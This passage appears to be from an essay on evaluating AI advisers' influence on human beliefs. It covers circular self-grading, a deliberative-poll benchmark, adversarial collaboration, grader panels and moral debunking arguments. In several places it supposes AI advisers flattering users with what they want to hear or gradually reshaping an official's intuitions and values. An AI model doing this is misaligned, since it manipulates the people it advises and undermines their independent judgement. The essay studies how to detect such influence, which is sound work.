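The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives an example from Jonathan Vogel that is closer to a self-graded test. Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time she looks, she notes the reading and, because she trusts the gauge, also notes that the tank contains that much fuel. After many matches, she concludes that the gauge is accurate. An adviser does the same thing if it declares 0.214 to be the warranted change, produces a change of 0.214 and records a success. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century philosopher, compared such procedures to testing a man's honesty by asking him whether he is honest.

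Alston thought that epistemically circular arguments could still justify beliefs. If the senses are in fact reliable, and people can be justified in trusting them without first proving this, then a good record can justify the belief that they are reliable. (*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that this position has more serious drawbacks than Alston realised.) But such an argument cannot rationally persuade anyone who truly doubts the source, because she will doubt the premises too. In later work quoted by the encyclopedia, Alston added that crystal-ball gazing, if it is reliable, will also have a record that shows it is. This does not help the official distinguish a good adviser from a bad one.

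The official cannot show that her own memory or reasoning is reliable without using them, so someone could object that her judgement is no better off than the adviser's. Alston would agree, since he argued that nobody can justify a belief by giving an argument for every premise. Circularity alone is therefore no reason to trust an adviser less than oneself. But the official can do without this adviser, unlike her own senses and reasoning. If an equally capable adviser disagrees with it, she also has a specific reason to doubt it. According to the encyclopedia, one explanation of what is wrong with circular arguments is that they cannot remove such a doubt once a person has a reason for it.

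An adviser usually isn't a basic source. Hospital records, for example, will show how many patients were readmitted, whatever the adviser thinks. The adviser becomes something like a basic source for the official when nobody else can assess the evidence, which will happen more often as advisers come to know more than everyone around them. Even then, self-grading is useful when it produces a failure. If the adviser sets the warranted change at 0.2 in one session and 0.6 in another, at least one figure is wrong, and the tester can see that without an outside standard.

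### Comparing advisers with a deliberating public

One outside standard is what ordinary people conclude when they have time, balanced information and discussion with people who disagree. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens on policy proposals before and after the citizens receive vetted briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI's influence by whether it changes people's views the way such polls do.

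The study used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, and randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a topic from the polls and the rest discussed travel. The models were not told to persuade anyone. Everyone rated the proposals on a 0-to-10 scale before and after the conversation.

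Opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls. The association was statistically significant both for proposals about American policy (p = 0.02) and for proposals about how chatbots should behave (p = 0.01), and people who talked about travel showed no such association. The match is therefore unlikely to be chance, but these p-values don't show how close it is. Deliberation in the American policy polls had also brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together, whereas talking to a model did not (+0.03, which could easily be chance). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, although their data don't confirm this.

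The six models had very similar effects, with no significant overall difference between them on any topic after correction for multiple comparisons. This is reassuring about the risk that one company's model will pull its users in an unusual direction, but we would also expect similar effects if all the models shared a worldview. Comparing the models with each other would never reveal that shared worldview. Comparing them with the polls could, because the poll results came from people.

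This kind of comparison can also catch an adviser who moves listeners in the opposite direction from the citizens, which the evidence swap misses. Suppose citizens start at 0.5 and weigh the home-visit trial as both advisers do. They would move up to 0.75 after a favourable result and down to 0.25 after an unfavourable one. The hopeful adviser would move a listener from 0.5 to 0.75 even after the unfavourable result, and the doubtful adviser would diverge from the citizens after a favourable one. If the hopeful adviser's optimism rests on two earlier trials, the organisers can add those trials to the briefing and see whether the gap closes.

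But the benchmark replaces the adviser's worldview with another. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts cannot do this from a "view from nowhere". They add that deliberative polling has its roots in Western liberal democracy, that all their data are American, and that old polls go out of date. The organisers also choose the proposals. Of the 65 listed in the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, 36 come from the Meta Community Forum, a poll about chatbots, and Meta makes one of the six models. Hewitt and colleagues say that a model's divergence from the polls would be especially concerning if it benefited the model's maker, and the choice of poll could raise the same concern.

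The organisers' worldview is at least easier to inspect. Anyone can read the briefing materials, see which experts appeared, and run a rival poll, and none of this depends on the adviser. The citizens' own starting points also vary, so no single starting credence sets the result. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, who made the benchmark, claim little for it. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, they warn developers not to train models to match the polls, because a perfect match is not the ideal, though they treat a zero or negative correlation as a cause for concern. They also assume that another random sample of the public would have moved in much the same way, and accept that a model could move people in the right direction with bad arguments. An adviser might even do better than a poll, and then it would not be a fault to diverge from it.

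*DeliberationBench* does not measure tracking, because nobody changed the evidence. An adviser that would have said the same thing whatever the trials had found could still match the polls. To get a warranted change from deliberation, organisers would need to run two polls on the same question, one with a briefing that reports a favourable trial and one with a briefing that reports an unfavourable trial, and take the difference between the shifts in opinion. This would be feasible with harmless invented programmes but expensive, since the four existing polls each had between 393 and 962 American participants.

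### Opponents who agree in advance

A supporter and an opponent of home visits could also set the standard together. Before anyone sees the trial's result, each writes down how far a favourable or an unfavourable result would shift the odds. If both say a factor of three, as the hopeful and doubtful advisers would, the tester has a standard that neither side can later dismiss. If one says five and the other says two, reversing the trial's result should change the odds by a factor of between 4 and 25 (2² and 5²), and an adviser outside that range fails by both sides' standards.

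Such agreements are called adversarial collaborations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one among 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about how much danger AI poses to humanity in the next century. They looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, and the institute scored each question by how far its answer would move a person's forecast. In the institute's worked example, an imaginary participant called Eve puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent. Her forecast would stay the same if a cyberattack killed or injured at least a hundred people before 2030, so the cyberattack question scores zero for her. A tester could use the same method to avoid running an evidence swap on a trial that neither side cares about.

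This is also hard to do. According to *Why They Disagree*, the collaboration took months and produced little convergence. That matters less to a tester than it seems, because she needs the two sides to agree only about what a trial would show, not about home visits. But they can agree only about evidence they foresee, and a very knowledgeable adviser may produce an argument neither had thought of. Their agreement also wouldn't bring their starting odds any closer together.

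### Graders who see things differently

When no agreement is possible, the tester can give the same conversations to graders with different outlooks and report each verdict separately. If a grader who believes in home visits and one who doubts them both say that the adviser buried the trial's result, that is strong evidence against the adviser. The evidence is weaker if only the doubter says so.

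Combining the verdicts by majority vote works well only if the graders make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that for panels of language models, the number of judges mattered less than how much their errors overlapped. If each grader is wrong on 20 per cent of conversations, a majority vote of three independent graders would be wrong on 10.4 per cent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the statistical model used in that study gives 18.4 per cent, and no number of extra graders would bring it below about 17. Telling one model to play a believer and then a doubter probably won't make its errors independent, so some of the graders should be people.

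*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models treat different countries in international conflicts, used a model as its judge and checked it in three ways. A second model scored the same answers, both models rescored some of them with the countries' names hidden, and two people rated 50 pairs of answers without seeing the models' scores. Both judges ranked the models consistently, hiding the names made little difference, and the main judge agreed reasonably well with the human raters. A tester could similarly hide the health programme's name and see whether the scores change. This would detect a grader biased towards home visits, but not one that gives too much weight to interviews, because that bias does not depend on the programme's name.

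### Waiting for the answer

The remaining standard is the outcome. If the city funds the visits and readmissions fall, the hopeful adviser will have given the better forecast. Unlike scoring in odds or agreement between opponents, outcomes can test starting credences.

A few outcomes may be enough to favour one adviser's view. Suppose the two advisers assess several unrelated programmes, each from the same starting odds as before and each with one favourable trial. The hopeful adviser gives each programme a 0.964 probability of success, and the doubtful adviser gives it 0.25. Each success then favours the hopeful adviser's view by about 3.9 to 1, and five in a row favour it by about 850 to 1. Each failure favours the doubtful adviser's view by about 21 to 1, so that adviser could catch up quickly. An observer who started with no preference between the advisers would soon form one without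 having to trust either's account of the literature.

To score outcomes this way, the tester must fix the questions, the dates and the meaning of success before the advisers answer, so she is again choosing concepts. If the advisers disagree about whether readmissions are the right measure, a fall in readmissions won't settle their dispute. Some disputes also outlast any test. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics about AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe within the next thousand years. If they disagree with the worried experts partly about when it would happen, scores from the next decade can settle only part of the disagreement.

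## Moral questions, where the truth could not have been different

Outcomes can eventually show whether home visits reduce readmissions, but not who ought to get the visits. Suppose the city can afford visits for only 200 patients. The official asks her adviser whether the first places should go to the sickest patients or to those the visits would help most, and she comes away believing that the sickest should come first. The original test is whether she would have believed this if it had been false. On many views of morality, if this belief is true, it could not have been false.

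### A condition that every true belief meets

*Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras 2019) distinguishes contingent moral truths from basic ones. "Hitler is wicked" is contingent, because Hitler could have lived a different life. Basic moral truths have the form "for every x, if x has feature F, then x has moral feature M", where F is a non-moral feature. They hold in every possible situation, because two things cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral way. If the city's policy is unfair, then any policy that matches it in every non-moral respect, in matching circumstances, is unfair too. So if F is a full enough description of the policy and its circumstances, "any policy with F is unfair" is a moral truth that could not have been otherwise.

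Suppose the official has accepted the principle that when two patients would both gain from a visit, the sicker one has the stronger claim. On the standard account of counterfactuals, "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in the closest situations where A holds. If A holds in no situation, the conditional is true whatever C is. So if the principle is true and could not have been false, it is true that she would not have believed it had it been false, and also true that she would still have believed it. Her belief therefore meets Nozick's sensitivity condition even if she chose it by tossing a coin. A false belief would fail, but only because it is false, and whether it is false is what the tester wanted to find out. Roush's version does no better, since it uses a probability conditional on something that has probability zero.

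One could still imagine the basic moral truths being different. Clarke-Doane and Baras mention philosophers who think that moral principles have their own kind of necessity, which might leave room for this. But the trial, the adviser's training and the conversation would presumably all be the same, so the official would believe what she believes now, and every adviser would fail the test. Clarke-Doane and Baras object that this standard would condemn far too much. For example, if the truths that link brain states to conscious experiences had been different, people's beliefs about those links would also have stayed the same.

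The condition therefore passes every true belief in a basic moral principle on one reading and none on the other, so neither reading helps to compare advisers. An adviser's influence can still be tested, because the official can be unsure of a principle that could not have been different, just as a mathematician can be unsure of a theorem. Arguments can give the official good or bad reasons to change her mind.

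### The same problem in a debate about evolution

Philosophers had already met this difficulty when asking whether evolution discredits moral belief. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues against realists, who hold that some truths about what is good or right do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Street thinks natural selection has strongly shaped what people value. For example, people widely believe they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and ancestors with that tendency left more descendants. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, males might often have felt that the circumstances called for killing another male's young.

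A realist has to explain how natural selection's influence on our moral beliefs relates to the moral truth. If there is no relation, forming moral beliefs is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might reach the truth by luck, but most of our moral beliefs are probably wrong. The realist can instead claim that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis, which has to compete with others. Its main rival is that moral judgements helped our ancestors by getting them to behave in useful ways. For example, people who return favours tend to receive more of them, whether or not returning favours is right. Street prefers the rival because it is simpler and clearer and explains more.

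Her argument would apply to any cause that has shaped moral beliefs extensively, as long as the best explanation of its effects does not mention moral truth. An adviser's training seems to be such a cause. Engineers could explain why the adviser puts the sickest first by pointing to the text it learned from and the answers that raters preferred, without adding that the sickest should come first. The adviser may inherit whatever moral insight the people who wrote the text have. But raters also shape its views, and they may reward a moral view because it is pleasant to hear.

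Clarke-Doane and Baras defend a principle that would block the argument. They hold that evidence that doesn't show a belief to be false can undermine it only by giving a reason to doubt that it is sensitive or safe. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have had a false belief on the matter using the same method. The evolutionary story gives no reason to think that the basic moral truths could easily have been different, and its supporters often say that evolution was bound to give us some of the moral beliefs we hold. If those beliefs are true, they seem to be safe, and they are sensitive for the trivial reason above.

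Some critics reply that a belief also needs an explanatory connection to the fact it is about. Many realists try to defend moral beliefs without one. They might say that survival is good and that selection made people value survival, so people's belief matches the truth although neither caused the other. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, oppose replies of this general kind and list 17 philosophers who have made or defended them, including Nozick. A company could similarly argue that its adviser's moral views are broadly right because it trained the adviser to protect human welfare, and welfare is good. The conclusion may be true, but the argument uses one moral view to support others, and a company with a much worse idea of what is good could argue the same way.

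### Asking whether the belief could easily have been different

Safety is more useful to a tester than sensitivity, because even a belief in a necessary truth can be unsafe. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its opposite. Someone who gets the true belief from the pill could easily have got the false one, so her belief is unsafe even if the truth could not have been different.

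An adviser can be like the pill. Suppose a tester asks the adviser the official's question in 100 fresh conversations, and it argues for putting the sickest patients first in 70 and those who would benefit most first in the other 30. If listeners follow its advice, at least 30 per cent will end up with a false belief, whichever answer is correct. The tester doesn't need a view about who should come first to conclude this.

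If the adviser argues for the sickest all 100 times, the tester learns much less. The official could not easily have come away with a different belief, but that belief is safe only if it is also true, and a fanatic with a false principle would be just as consistent. The tester can measure only the stability of the advice, which is one part of safety.

The tester must also decide what counts as the same method. The official's method may have been to ask this version of this adviser, which always gives the same answer. Or it may have been to ask whichever adviser the city had bought, and the city nearly bought one that would have given her the opposite answer. Clarke-Doane and Baras acknowledge that nobody has a settled way to choose between such descriptions, so the tester should report results for both.

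Whether a belief is safe also depends on how the same method answers similar questions. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine someone who calculates tips by an unreliable rule that happens to give the right answer for 20 per cent of $9.98. Her belief about that tip is unsafe, because the same rule could easily have given her a wrong answer about another. So the tester should also ask the adviser who should come first for public housing or a kidney transplant. If it puts the worst off first for home visits but last for housing, and doesn't point to any difference that could justify this, its answer about home visits looks like luck.

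### Four substitutes for changing the moral truth

The tester cannot make a moral principle false, but she can change the non-moral facts on which a judgement rests, which is the closest substitute for the usual evidence swap. Clarke-Doane and Baras point out that contingent moral beliefs can be sensitive in the ordinary way, because if a particular act had not been wrong, it would have differed in some non-moral respect, and a person might have noticed the difference.

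For the official, the tester could prepare two trial reports. In the first, visits prevent a readmission for one in five of the sickest patients and one in ten of the others. In the second, visits do nothing for the sickest but still help one in ten of the others. Someone who puts the sickest first as long as they gain something should choose the sickest after the first report and the others after the second, and so should someone who wants the greatest total benefit. An adviser that recommends the sickest after both reports has therefore ignored the facts, and the tester can conclude this without deciding between the two principles.

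This does not test the principle itself. An adviser that put the highest taxpayers first would pass a similar test by following the tax records faithfully. The official most needs advice when rival principles conflict, such as when the sickest would gain a little and the others a lot, but the test works less well in those cases.

Another substitute, which also works for mathematical proofs, is to replace a good argument with a subtly flawed one. For example, the conclusion follows in this argument: the city should give the first places to the patients whom visits would help most; visits help the sickest most; so the sickest should come first. It no longer follows if the wording changes to this: the city should give the first places to the patients who need visits most; the sickest have the greatest needs; so the sickest should come first. The second version uses "need" in two senses, because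 a gravely ill patient has great needs but may gain nothing from a visit.

Suppose listeners who hear no argument give the conclusion a credence of 0.50, those who hear the valid argument give it 0.80, and those who hear the flawed one give it 0.77. Then 0.27 of the 0.30 rise did not require a valid argument. The listeners were probably responding to the adviser's fluency, or to premises they already liked. But swapping the arguments tests only whether listeners noticed the faulty step. A sound argument also needs true premises, and the tester cannot establish that a moral premise is true. She should therefore use flaws that people on both sides of the moral question would recognise.

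She can also vary the order and framing of cases. One group hears that under a policy 160 of the 200 patients stay out of hospital, and another hears that 40 of them go back. Under almost any moral theory, the description an official hears doesn't affect whether the policy is right, so the warranted change is zero. If the groups' credences that the policy is acceptable are 0.75 and 0.55, the framing has moved them by 0.20. Hearing about a neglected patient first may legitimately affect what an official notices, but once the official has heard every case and had time to think, the order should not affect her final view.

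The adviser may also be open to such effects. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. An adviser that gives the same advice however a question is worded may still have the wrong principle.

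The aim swap needs no change, because the facts and the moral truth are the same in both conversations. If the official ends at 0.8 when the adviser argues for the sickest and at 0.3 when it argues for the greatest benefit, the aim effect is 0.5, whichever policy is right. The swap does not test an adviser with one fixed moral outlook, which would pass just as the hopeful and doubtful advisers did.

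### People who followed moral advice in both directions

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) in effect carried out an aim swap in *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*. They asked an early version of ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments both for and against. They then showed one of these arguments to each of 767 Americans, who judged a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. People found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it, even when they knew that a chatbot had written the argument. About 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

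Nobody had told the model which side to take, so a person who asked it for moral advice could easily have received the opposite argument. The result therefore counts against the model on safety as well. It also shows that a tester cannot find out how much the advice mattered by asking the listeners.

The experiment used a short written argument, a famous hypothetical case and a model that is now very old. It shows that people can follow moral advice in either direction, but it provides little evidence of how they would respond in a long conversation with a current AI adviser about a decision whose consequences they will bear. The later persuasion experiments described above do not supply that evidence. The political issues that Hackenburg and colleagues used mix moral questions with factual ones, so a change of opinion could come from either. In the charity experiment, the AI argued only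 for giving, so its effect cannot be compared with that of an AI arguing against giving.

### When the adviser shapes the intuitions

People often test a moral principle against their intuitions about particular cases. If a principle implies that the city should abandon a dying patient to save a small sum, most people count that against the principle. The intuition seems to serve as evidence about the principle, as a trial result does for a factual claim.

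Some philosophers hold that a claim's seeming true can itself justify believing it. Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss this idea using the case of Sara, who has always thought incest wrong, even where it harms nobody, and then finds that she can give no reason. On this view, her belief is still justified if such incest still seems wrong to her after reflection. But if how things seem to someone is evidence, an adviser that changes how things seem to the official has changed her evidence. The official's belief will then fit her evidence, just as the beliefs of a listener who trusts a liar fit what the liar told her.

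Street's account of reflection makes the problem worse. She argues that people can only judge some of their values by others, and can't step outside all of them to sort the true from the false. If an influence has distorted the whole set, people who reflect are checking distorted values against other distorted values. An adviser that the official has consulted every day for a year may have shaped both the principle and the intuitions she uses to check it.

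A tester can guard against this by recording people's intuitions before they meet the adviser. Suppose a group of officials judges ten cases, and the adviser's principle agrees with their majority view in four. After a month with the adviser, it agrees in nine. The officials may sincerely report that the principle fits their intuitions, but five of those nine agreements appeared only after they met the adviser. The tester should count the original four as independent support and treat the other five as changes that need explaining.

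The official's earlier intuitions were not necessarily better. They also came from upbringing, habit and perhaps evolution, and many people have improved their moral views by learning to see a situation differently. A description of a patient's lonely evenings may help her notice something she had overlooked. One way to test the new intuition is to let an opponent choose a second set of cases and to explain to her how the adviser chose the first. If she still has it after both, it depends less on the adviser's selection, although the adviser may still have influenced how she sees the second set.

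### Learning that another adviser would have led elsewhere

Now suppose the official learns that the city chose between two advisers by tossing a coin, and that the other adviser would have convinced her to put the greatest benefit first. The coin toss affected her belief about who should get the visits, but it has no bearing on whether that belief is true. Philosophers call such a factor an irrelevant influence.

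Not every cause of a belief is irrelevant in this way. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that the baby's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a reason for it. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses a more troubling case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. He suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

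Vavova uses an imagined experiment to show why it is a mistake to carry on believing and be grateful for the lucky choice. People read some data about pet therapy after experimenters have secretly primed half of them to find it convincing. A participant who then learns of the priming cannot dismiss the worry by reasoning that, since pet therapy works, she must have been in the other half. She has good reason to think there is a 50 per cent chance that the priming distorted her reading. It is possible that an experimenter was primed too, but the experimenter has no evidence of this.

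Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. "Independent" means the reason must not rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. The official therefore cannot defend her adviser by saying that it was right to put the sickest first. She needs another reason to trust it more than its rival.

If she has none, and exactly one of the two answers is right, she should give her adviser's answer a probability of about 0.5. If she has good grounds to think that her adviser is right on 90 per cent of such questions and the other adviser on 60 per cent, and their errors are independent, the probability that hers is right when they disagree is (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 0.86. Nobody can calculate such figures from a record of past moral answers, because nobody has a list of the correct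 ones. But the substitutes described above can supply some independent grounds. If the other adviser ignored the trial results and reversed its advice when the tester reworded the question, the official has a reason to trust it less that does not depend on her view of the sickest patients.

According to Vavova, White thinks these worries come down to disagreement, and that Cohen should be troubled because equally intelligent people think otherwise. Vavova disagrees, because if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would dissent, yet each person would still have reason to doubt her beliefs. Similarly, the official would have no less reason for doubt if every city used the same adviser and every official agreed with her.

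A different reply is that two conflicting moral views can both be reasonable on the same evidence, so the official need not worry if she learns that she might have held the other one. Vavova accepts that this may remove some of the threat. But the official can still discover that she broke her own standards, for instance if she values consistency and finds that the adviser led her to treat similar patients differently.

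None of this gives the official a reason to adopt the opposite view, since the other adviser's influence may be equally irrelevant. *Debunking Moral Beliefs* describes the proper conclusion of a debunking argument as withholding judgement, not denying the original belief. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi, 2023) calls less clear cases grey. In these cases, discovering an irrelevant influence causes worry without justifying giving up the belief, though it may still give a person reason to inquire further. The official could read both advisers' best arguments, ask patients and colleagues, and check whether her view survives. If she has to allocate the places tomorrow, she might choose a policy that is not seriously wrong under either principle, such as excluding only the patients who would gain nothing.

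### What tracking means to realists and anti-realists

For a realist, the official's belief tracks the truth only if something connects it with a moral truth that does not depend on her attitudes or the adviser's. Realists disagree about what this connection could be. Some identify moral facts with natural facts, such as facts about welfare, which can cause people to form beliefs. If they are right, changing the facts about the patients comes close to changing the moral truth, but the tester must first know which natural facts are the moral ones. Other realists deny that moral facts cause anything, which makes tracking harder to explain. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation fail. *Reason monolithism* (2023) presents T. M. Scanlon's realism as doing without such a relation but facing another version of Street's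 dilemma.

Anti-realists think that moral truth depends on people's attitudes. In one version that Street describes, the official has a reason to put the sickest first if she would still judge so after bringing all her values into balance, and otherwise she does not. She can still be wrong, because her present opinion may conflict with values she holds more deeply. The truth could also have been different, since she could have had different values. This largely removes the difficulty about necessary truths for claims about her own reasons, because the tester can compare the actual case with one in which different values make the truth different.

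Suppose two officials consult the same adviser about the same patients. On reflection, one cares most about the worst off and the other about total health. If the adviser helps each of them work out what her values imply, the first might end up with a credence of 0.8 that the sickest should have priority, and the second with a credence of 0.2. An anti-realist of this kind can count that difference as tracking. To rule out flattery, the tester should include officials whose initial opinion conflicts with their deeper values, and check whether the adviser follows the values or the opinion.

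This account has a serious weakness when the adviser is persuasive. Street lets moral truth depend on people's attitudes "however we originally came to have them", so an adviser that gradually replaced the official's values would also change what is true for her, making its own advice correct. A tester who takes this view should judge the advice by the values the official held before she met the adviser, even though people sometimes have good reason to change their values.

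The realist would judge the two officials differently. If both are answering the same question about the same patients, and the right answer does not depend on who asks, the adviser has left at least one of them with a mistaken view.
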